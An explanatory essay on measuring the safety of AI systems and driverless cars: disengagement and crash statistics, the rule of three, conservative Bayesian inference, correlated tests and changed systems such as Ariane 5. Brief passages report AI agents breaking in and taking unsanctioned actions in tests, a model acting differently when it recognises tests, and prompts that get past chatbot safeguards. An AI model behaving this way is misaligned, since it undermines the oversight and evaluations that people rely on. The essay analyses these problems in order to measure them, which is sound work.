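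Incident rates can depend heavily on test conditions and definitions. In its own review, Anthropic initially found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or one per 47,000, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. Both rates come from tests of AI agents, and they differ by a factor of nearly 4,000. They aren't really comparable, because the models were partly different and a break-in is a narrower category than an unsanctioned action.

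### Disengagements in California

Driverless cars have the best-developed records of any AI system, but US companies must report only their crashes to the federal government, not their mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders can count its competitors' crashes but can't calculate how often they happen. Santoro is therefore too generous in saying that the denominator problem largely doesn't exist for driverless cars because regulators can divide crashes by miles.

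Mileage is available for the California road tests that Pan and colleagues reanalysed. The tests produced 479 disengagements in two years. To find out whether each company was improving, the researchers used a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of independent events:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven in month t × exp(α + βt).

Here α sets the starting rate and β sets the trend. The rate stays constant if β is zero and falls by the same percentage each month if β is negative. Because the formula includes miles, a company that drives twice as far in a month should have twice as many disengagements, and this does not count as a deterioration.

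Under the Poisson model, each monthly count has a variance equal to its expected value. To check this, Pan and colleagues divided the squared gap between each month's observed and expected counts by the expected count, then averaged the results over the months with an allowance for the fitted parameters. The average, φ, should be close to 1. A much higher value suggests that disengagements cluster. For example, one confusing set of roadworks might cause five disengagements in a week, which would be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

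| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

The remedy is to multiply each standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an estimate, by the square root of φ, which raises Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016. Waymo's estimated trend is −0.021. That was nearly two standard errors below zero before the correction, which many researchers would take as a sign of improvement, but is only 1.3 standard errors below zero after it. The intervals in the table extend 1.96 corrected standard errors on either side of the estimate. Waymo's interval is compatible with anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 30% over two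 years.

The correction in effect treats Waymo's 224 disengagements as roughly 110 independent ones and Pony AI's 43 as about 14. It doesn't explain the clusters, which could come from changes in the routes or the mix of cars. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress.

This correction would also be useful for AI agents, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake on the same faulty website.

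A low disengagement rate also doesn't imply a low crash rate, because disengagements often depend on the test driver's decision to take over. A nervous driver who grabs the wheel at every junction will produce many disengagements and perhaps no crashes. Another driver may fail to notice the car drifting towards a cyclist, so there's no disengagement even though the car behaved dangerously. Once a company removes the driver, disengagements of this kind disappear whether or not the car has become safer. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against adding disengagements and collisions together without an explicit way of weighting their severity.

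### What the regulator counts as a crash

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its original definition of a crash was very broad. Waymo describes it as any physical contact that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. Companies may also have to report a crash in which their car touched nothing but allegedly contributed to it. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park counted as having crashed. An amendment that took effect in 2025 brought the property damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers.

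Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, and many don't report it even then. IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Comparing driverless-car records directly with police records would therefore count scrapes for driverless cars but leave out much more serious collisions for human drivers.

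Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo's cars in six months. But in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. The 2025 amendment also makes comparisons over time harder, because the number of reported crashes could fall that year even if the cars drove no differently.

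### Driverless cars against human drivers

The IIHS study is the most useful independent comparison. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, deleted hundreds of duplicates, and removed cases where the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no crash had happened. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. A deployed airbag made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who left the scene did not.

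Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes met this standard. Waymo was involved in 89 of them, 64 with nobody at the wheel. Those 64 happened over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, Waymo's crash rate is probably between 60% and 76% lower.

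The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistency over which crashes count as police-reportable may explain the San Francisco figure. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the source of these figures, calls the method unsustainable because researchers can't keep reading every crash description as fleets grow.

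Waymo avoids much of this judgement by focusing on crashes with injuries or deployed airbags, which are easier to identify in both sets of records. Its latest peer-reviewed paper, published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%.

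Waymo's newer figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles in five areas. Waymo produced them itself, using the published methods. The crash numbers in the last column are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo crashes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183 |
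| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80 |
| Airbag deployed in the driverless car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 13 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3 |

Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 79% to 85% for injury crashes, based on 183 crashes, and from about 85% to 99% for serious crashes, based on only three. The count of three could rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and lists the severity as unknown until it gets one.

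When the crash rates of two fleets are compared, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller fleet's crash count. Waymo shows that once human drivers have covered about 100 million miles, adding billions more makes almost no difference to the uncertainty interval. Infobae makes a common mistake when it says that direct comparison is limited because Waymo's mileage is so small beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

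Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers its cars are compared with. Its baseline covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco baseline and 1.95 on the Phoenix one. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than the San Francisco baseline, but would have only 66% fewer if they were compared with the Phoenix one.

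The baseline also adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates human drivers never report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures show an 82% reduction with no such adjustment, so the adjustment probably doesn't account for most of the result.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Police statistics record a collision between two human drivers as one crash but two vehicles, while Waymo's record of a collision with a human driver counts one vehicle. US drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a driverless fleet with the lower figure would make it look nearly twice as bad as it is.

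Waymo also argues for quoting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. The same argument applies to any mean time between incidents. Raising an agent's average time between incidents from 1,000 hours to 2,000 prevents 50 incidents in every 100,000 hours. Raising it from 10,000 hours to 11,000 also adds 1,000 hours to the average, but prevents only about one.

### What the critics say

Some critics object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, who may be tired, distracted or driving an old car. Infobae reports their argument that new vehicles full of sensors mainly demonstrate the benefits of automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, found some evidence against this in a study of insurance claims it conducted with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of models from 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer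 than human drivers of all cars. This answers the objection about old cars fairly well, but not the one about drunk or distracted drivers, who also drive new cars. Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A driverless car that blocks a fire engine without touching it isn't counted in a table of injury crashes. Another limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures don't cover freeways or snow, and they average over many versions of the software.

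An average also doesn't show which kinds of crashes remain. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where its baseline predicts 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against a predicted 169, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars were rarely the striking vehicle. The IIHS results suggest that the way the cars brake doesn't make others more likely to hit them, since human drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended each other.

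These objections cast more doubt on the size of the reduction than on whether there is one. An independent study and results for several different outcomes all show a reduction, and a large one remains after correcting for the known mismatches. The evidence applies to one company's cars, on the kinds of roads where it operates.

### Deaths

The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because its cars haven't driven enough miles to show whether their rate differs from that of human drivers. It counts deaths together with serious injuries, which is better than leaving them out, because otherwise a car that killed people instead of injuring them would appear to be improving.

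But the 95% reduction in that combined category is based on about three crashes and would be the same whether all or none of them were fatal, so it doesn't show that deaths fell by 95%. The causes of fatal crashes may also differ from those of serious injuries in general. Waymo says its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving, which is plausible but isn't a measurement of how much deaths fell.

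The company has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what its software would have done in them. The software avoided every crash when it took the role of the driver who started it, and 82% when it took the role of the other driver. These figures depend on the accuracy of the simulation. They also cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they leave out any fatal mistakes that the software might make but a person never would.

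## What a period without incidents proves

When a system has had no incidents, dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate of zero, which nobody should believe, and dividing exposure by incidents gives no value. A clean record is still evidence of safety, because a dangerous system would probably have had an incident. The strength of that evidence depends on the amount of exposure and on what people had reason to believe about the system beforehand.

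### The rule of three

Suppose incidents happen at a constant rate λ, and a system has had none over an exposure of T. The chance of such a record is exp(−λT), the survival formula again. The higher the rate, the smaller that chance. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which it falls to 5%:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

If incidents occur at a constant rate, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate after a period without incidents is about three divided by the hours run. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because ln(20) is 2.996. After 1,000 hours without an incident, the bound is three incidents per 1,000 hours, so the record supports a mean time between incidents of at least 333 hours, a third of the time the system has run. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the figure drops to 217 hours.

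A 95% confidence bound means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because most systems that pass may still be bad. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 agents for 1,000 hours each. Ten of them never cause incidents, and the other 990 each cause one per 300 hours on average. All ten good agents finish with clean records, but so do about 35 of the bad ones, by luck. More than three-quarters of the agents with clean records are therefore worse than the bound.

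The rule also requires a period chosen without looking at when the incidents happened. An agent that causes one incident per 1,000 hours will cause about 100 in 100,000 hours, and the longest gap between them will typically be about 5,000 hours. If its developer advertises only that gap, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one incident per 1,700 hours, which is lower than the agent's true rate.

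A record with one incident can still support a bound, but the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7. With two incidents, it rises to 6.3. A developer with one incident therefore needs about 58% more exposure to support the same bound as a developer with none.

### A million clean conversations

Suppose a company reviews one million of its chatbot's conversations and finds no severe incidents, defined here as the chatbot giving someone a working recipe for a deadly poison. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as three per million. At a billion conversations a day, that would be 3,000 severe incidents a day.

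The true number might be zero, since 3,000 is an upper limit and not an estimate. Even that limit depends on four assumptions.

The review is evidence about all conversations only if the company picked its sample at random. If it left out the 1% in which users had switched off data sharing, the review provides no evidence about those 10 million conversations a day, and people looking for poison recipes may well be more likely than others to switch it off.

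The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every severe incident. If they notice each one with probability d, the bound becomes 3/(dT). If they would recognise only a quarter of working recipes, for example, the bound is 12 per million, or 12,000 a day.

A period without incidents supports a claim about later safety only if the underlying incident rate does not rise afterward. An incident-free review of a chatbot in March is weak evidence about its safety in November if users have since found a new way around its safeguards and shared it online.

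Finally, the conversations must be independent. If the million conversations came from 20,000 people who had 50 each, and whether the chatbot gives out recipes depends entirely on how a person habitually phrases questions, the company has closer to 20,000 observations than a million. The bound then rises to 150 per million, or 150,000 severe incidents a day.

To show with 95% confidence that severe incidents occur less than once a day, the company would have to review three billion conversations, or three days' worth, and find no severe incidents. At a minute per conversation, the review would take nearly 28,000 people working for a year. The company would therefore have to rely on automated graders, even though they make errors.

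### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses their study as a benchmark. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet had driven nearly that distance by June 2026, but the calculation applies only to a record with no deaths.

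A car at least as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test. One exactly as safe would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would have about a 75% chance. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that a car is more dangerous than a human driver.

For systems whose failure could kill many people, engineers sometimes set a far stricter target of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting a claim to meet this target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it still takes 342 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that nobody can establish such rates for life-critical software by testing it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*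 (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) still cites their paper for this conclusion.

AI systems can accumulate operating time quickly because many copies can run at once. A million copies of an agent would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But someone would have to check all those hours for incidents, and the developer would have to leave the agent unchanged throughout.

In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a paper from Intel, Weast (2020) wants a driverless car's sensors to run for an average of 10 million hours between dangerous failures. Weast says that demonstrating this would take 10 million hours without a dangerous failure, and converts that to 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. The correct figure is 300 million miles. However, the rule of three requires 30 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence, or about 900 million miles at the same speed. Redundancy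 may reduce the amount of testing needed.

Weast proposes giving the car two separate sensing systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), each good enough to drive the car alone. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could test each system to the 10,000-hour standard within months.

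This calculation holds only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose 1% of each system's failures have a cause that affects both, such as heavy snow. The systems will fail together about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as the calculation predicts. Testing each system separately for about 10,000 hours would probably reveal only one or two failures, far too few to show whether 1% of them have a shared cause. The same problem arises if a developer uses one AI model to monitor another and multiplies their failure rates, since the same trick may fool two models with similar training.

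### An even bet

The rule of three limits the rate. Someone deciding whether to keep using a system may care more about the chance that the next month will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini derived a simple answer in 1993, which is that after a clean period of length t₀, the chance of surviving a further period t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a year without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next year without one, and the same holds for any other length of time.

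The derivation uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs in the light of evidence. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible someone finds each possible rate before seeing the record. Littlewood and Strigini's result follows from a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible. Multiplying it by the chance of the clean record, exp(−λt₀), and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the updated distribution

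t₀ exp(−λt₀).

At a given rate λ, the chance of going a further time t without an incident is exp(−λt). The average of this chance over the updated distribution is the integral of t₀ exp(−λ(t₀ + t)) over λ from zero to infinity, which equals t₀/(t₀ + t).

| Further period after 1,000 clean hours | Chance that it is also clean |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 99% |
| 111 hours | 90% |
| 1,000 hours | 50% |
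| 9,000 hours | 10% |

By this formula, a 99% chance of a clean year requires 99 clean years first. The formula also makes the mean time between failures (MTBF) infinite, because the updated distribution leaves enough probability on failure rates close to zero. The median wait for the next failure is t₀, so after a clean record the median should be reported instead of the mean.

A flat prior is quite pessimistic, though it sounds neutral. It assigns 1,000 times as much weight to rates between one and ten failures an hour as to rates between one and ten per 1,000 hours, because the first range is 1,000 times as wide. Few people would believe that about a product a company was ready to sell. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on low rates and raises the chance of survival from 50% to 71%. A prior that makes every power of ten equally plausible is much too optimistic,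 because after any clean period, however short, it implies certainty that the system will never fail.

With a flat prior, the probability that the true rate is below 3/t₀ is 95%, which matches the 95% confidence bound from the rule of three. In the driverless-car calculation, Zhao and colleagues find that the two methods require distances that differ by exactly one mile. So anyone who reads a 95% confidence bound as a 95% probability is in effect using a flat prior, usually without knowing it.

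### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and a flat prior leaves that knowledge out. But few could specify a full prior, which gives the plausibility of every possible failure rate. Most could defend only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". Many different priors fit that statement, and when a record contains few or no failures, the choice among them can determine the conclusion.

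*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids the choice by looking for the worst curve that fits. The driverless-car study shows how it works.

Zhao and colleagues imagine a company aiming for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a death rate of ε = 1.09 per 10 billion miles. Before any road tests, the assessor states 90% confidence that the company has succeeded. This belief is partial because it doesn't specify how the 90% is distributed among rates below the target, or how the remaining 10% is distributed above it.

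The next step is to find the prior that fits this belief but leads to the lowest final confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, meaning that its rate is no higher than p = 1.09 per 100 million miles. A clean record shifts belief towards lower rates, because they make such a record more likely. The worst prior therefore puts the whole 90% at the highest rate the belief allows, which is the target, ε. It puts the other 10% just above p, where the car is less safe than a human driver but still fairly likely to produce a clean record.

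The last step is to update that prior on the record. Writing θ for the initial 90%, the confidence in the claim after n miles without a death is close to

θ exp(−εn) / [θ exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) exp(−pn)].

Setting this equal to 95% and solving for n gives 69 million miles, about a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock's method requires. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence in the target, n is 476 million miles. The other rows in this table follow from the same formula.

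| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who thinks the company is equally likely to have hit or missed its target needs almost exactly the test distance given in the RAND study. An assessor who is already 95% confident that the car is 100 times safer can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe without any road tests, but this offers little reassurance because the confidence doesn't come from testing.

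Under this method, no number of miles without a death can support a claim that the death rate is below the target, because the assessor expressed no belief about any lower rate. Supporting a claim only slightly weaker than the target takes far more miles than the RAND method requires.

If one death occurs, the distance required for the same claim and the same 90% belief rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. That figure comes from applying the formula in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study that works through several such cases. A death would be extremely surprising if the car were nearly perfect, so the worst prior now places the 90% at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. The study sets that floor at one death per million billion miles, to allow for accidents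 such as a burst tyre. If the floor were 1,000 times higher, the car would need about 920 million miles, whereas the floor made no difference when the record was clean.

### When the tests resemble each other

All these calculations treat each mile or conversation as a separate piece of evidence, but the results of AI tests are often related. Suppose a developer writes 200 prompts asking for dangerous information and uses a program to reword them into 100,000 versions. If the chatbot refuses all of them, the rule of three suggests that it answers at most 0.003% of such requests. But if its response depends only on the underlying request, the developer has effectively run only 200 tests, and the bound is 1.5%.

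*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if an assessor merely suspects a problem of this kind. In its model, each test has the same overall chance x of failing, but the chance of a failure immediately after another failure is a separate number, q. If q equals x, the tests are independent, and the chance of n clean tests is (1 − x)ⁿ. If q is 1, every test has the same result as the first. The chance of a clean record is then 1 − x however many tests there are, so a million clean tests provide no more evidence than one.

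In an example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most one in 100,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). The assessor wants to claim that it fails on at most one in 10,000, the requirement at the strictest level of a widely used industrial safety standard. The table shows what Salako and Zhao's formula gives if the assessor also thinks there is a 1% chance that the tests are positively correlated, meaning that one failure makes another more likely.

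| Clean tests | Least confidence in the claim if the tests are certainly independent | Least confidence with a 1% suspicion of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

If the assessor starts with a 1% suspicion that the testing is flawed, further clean tests eventually reduce their confidence. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands should fail about ten times in a million, so a spotless record over that many demands may mean that the test cases were all easy or that whoever checked the results was missing failures. The suspicion hardly mattered at first, but it becomes the best remaining explanation as the clean record grows.

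Slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise a confidence bound on the failure rate. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure give a 99% confidence bound of 4.7 failures per 100,000 demands if the tests are certain to be independent. A 0.35% probability that they are not independent raises the bound to one failure in ten demands. That is about 2,000 times higher, though Salako and Zhao call this four orders of magnitude, which would be 10,000 times.

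These are worst cases, and a reasonable assessor might not lose confidence so quickly. Confidence falls to 0.3% because the worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly one failure in 100,000 and allows for nothing better. If the assessor thinks the system may have no faults, further clean tests never lower confidence. Salako and Zhao consider a nuclear protection system simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it is free of faults. With the same 1% suspicion, confidence in the claim would rise towards a ceiling of 98.6%. They don't think self-driving software could be treated this way, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. A general-purpose chatbot seems even less likely to qualify.

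A few isolated failures can help because they rule out the possibility that every test must turn out the same way and show that the checkers can recognise at least some failures. Confidence can then approach 100%, but only after a great many clean tests. A developer can also test its checkers without waiting for real failures, by planting fake ones among the results and counting how many the checkers catch. This doesn't show whether the test cases are too easy. Checking that requires comparing them with what users actually ask.

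### How much of the answer is the prior?

The obvious objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that its most impressive conclusions come mainly from the prior. In the driverless-car example, a car just as deadly as a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death. A car 100 times safer would be only about twice as likely to do so, so the record raises the odds in the car's favour only from 9 to 1 (90%) to 19 to 1 (95%).

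Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that justifying beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars "remains an unsolved problem". Salako and Muhammad likewise say that the partial beliefs strongly influence the result. A prior that is conservative for one question may also be too optimistic for another. An engineer who finds the worst prior for the average failure rate and then uses it to calculate confidence in a bound can end up overconfident.

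Specifying less of a prior can also increase the number of failure-free demands needed to support a claim. With a flat prior, a system that handles 4,602 demands without a failure has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without one, in line with Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probability that the flat prior puts in each of three ranges, and assumed the worst about everything else. The system then needed between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands to support the same claim, depending on where they drew the boundaries between ranges. Most of the confidence that people get from a flat prior therefore comes from details of its shape that they may not have meant to assume.

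So the objection applies to flat priors as well, and avoiding priors doesn't fully solve the problem. The rule of three needs no prior, but it isn't enough to work out how likely a system is to be safe. In the example of the 1,000 agents, that probability depended on how many were safe to begin with. An advantage of conservative Bayesian inference is that the assumption is explicit, so a regulator who finds 90% too generous can substitute 50% and see that the required distance becomes 273 million miles.

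It is harder to justify a figure like 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on a simple backup system that brings the car safely to a stop and doesn't rely on machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They would also look at how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound. Some AI agents could have an equivalent, such as a short piece of ordinary code that blocks every command to delete a table. Engineers can inspect such code thoroughly, so it could justify strong confidence that the agent won't delete a table. There is no comparable backup to stop a chatbot from giving subtly wrong medical advice.

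Past experience is also hard to use when the safety target is extreme. To check directly whether an earlier car was 100 times safer than a human driver, its developer would need about 27.5 billion miles without a death. Nobody can find out how often engineers who were 90% confident of hitting such a target were right, because that would take even more driving than testing a single car.

The method is much more useful for less demanding claims. With 90% initial confidence that a system meets a target of at most one failure per 10,000 miles, the formula requires about 830 clean miles to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 miles. The rule of three requires about 3,000. Someone could also check the initial confidence, since 30,000 clean miles would be enough to show that an earlier system had met the target. Many everyday claims about AI agents, such as how often they book the wrong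 flight, fall in this range.

The company that reviewed a million conversations might want to claim at most one severe incident per million. Under the rule of three, it would need three million conversations without one, so its review is too small. If the company says it was already 90% confident that the true rate was 100 times lower, it needs only about 755,000 under conservative Bayesian inference, so its review is large enough. With an initial confidence of 50%, it needs nearly three million. The company has a reason to prefer 90%, so someone with no stake in the result should set the initial confidence before anyone reads the conversations.

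## Why a past record may not cover a changed system

A clean record supports a forecast only if the incident rate stays the same throughout the record and the forecast period. Statisticians call a process *stationary* if its probabilities don't change over time. A pump that moves the same liquid at the same pressure is roughly stationary until it wears out. AI systems often aren't stationary, because developers replace the model, owners rewrite its instructions and connect new tools, and users change what they ask for.

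The incident rate in ordinary use is an average over many conditions, weighted by how common each one is. An update can change the rate under any of those conditions, and a new group of users can change how common each condition is, even if the software stays the same. In 1996 Europe lost the first Ariane 5 rocket to software that had worked well on Ariane 4 and had hardly changed since.

### Ariane 5

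On 4 June 1996 the rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds after its main engine ignited, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The failure happened in five steps:

1. A routine for aligning the unit before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this let the ground team restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had no use for it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.
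2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4.
3. A number related to that velocity grew too large for the 16-bit format into which the routine converted it.
4. The conversion had no protection against this error, so the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
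5. The main computer mistook the failed unit's diagnostic data for flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the velocity-related number on Ariane 4's trajectory but not on Ariane 5's.

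Ariane 4 never had this failure because its trajectory kept the number below the limit. More clean Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about what happened above that limit. The Inquiry Board found that a ground test feeding a simulated Ariane 5 flight into the unit would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran that test because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The engineers also left the real units out of the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified.

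ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) promised to switch the routine off after lift-off and to test the unit's electronics on real trajectories.

### What changes in an AI system

A new model version can change the incident rate substantially. Claude 3 Haiku's successor broke rules about half as often on Princeton's airline tasks, and OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut non-compliant responses in some sensitive conversations by an estimated two-thirds. In these cases, the old version's record would have overstated the new version's rate by a factor of two or three. Both changes were improvements, but if a new version were worse by the same factor, the old record would dangerously understate its rate.

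The model can stay the same while the system around it changes. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. The technician then does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed. If the assistant's earlier record dates from when every procedure in the library was current, that record provides little evidence about this risk.

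Wider permissions can turn near misses into incidents. Suppose an agent may read files but not delete them, and it wrongly tries to delete one about once every 5,000 tasks. Over 100,000 tasks, a permission check blocks about 20 attempts, and the agent has no harmful incidents. If its owner then lets it delete files, it will cause about one harmful incident per 5,000 tasks without behaving any differently. The owner could have predicted this rate from the blocked attempts, but not from the record of harmful incidents alone.

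New users bring new requests, and attackers look for the ones that cause failures. Attackers therefore shift use towards the conditions where incidents are most frequent, as PRISM Eval did when it automatically refined its test prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Ordinary users might take months to find it by chance, but once an attacker finds it and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day.

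If a model can recognise tests, its incident rate in testing can differ from its rate in use even if nothing changes over time. If it recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, testing measures (1 − r)λ instead of λ, the incident rate in use. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean tests support an upper bound of one incident per 10,000 uses if the model recognises none of them, but only one per 1,000 if it recognises 90%. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no evidence about ordinary use.

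A model can also behave worse if it concludes that it is being tested, because it may take risks that it would avoid if the consequences were real. In the 2026 break-in that worried Anthropic most, a Claude model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation while it attacked a real organisation. Tests can therefore overestimate the rate of incidents in deployment as well as underestimate it.

### "Proven in use"

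Two functional-safety standards let engineers reuse software that is "proven in use", meaning it has a good record, without repeating all the work of certifying it. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). For functions in continuous use, SIL 1, the least strict, allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 operating hours, and SIL 2 allows less than one per million.

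Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, gives an invented example of how an argument from past operation can fail. A temperature sensor's software has run for half a million hours without a failure, more than the 300,000 the rule of three requires for SIL 1. The supplier then sells it with new peripheral chips to a plant where extreme conditions occur every day. In earlier plants these conditions were rare, and operators shut everything down and restarted the software after them. The new plant doesn't restart the software, so error messages pile up, a memory buffer overflows and the sensor fails about once every two weeks, roughly 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows. An assessor had judged the old and new uses "sufficiently similar", which Ladkin says was the test in IEC 61508 at the time.

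IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification for reusing software at SIL 1 and SIL 2, sets stricter conditions. It requires documented evidence that the earlier use included every combination of inputs, order of operations and timing for which the supplier claims the software is proven, with the same relative frequency as in the new use. The hardware and the pattern of demand must also be identical.

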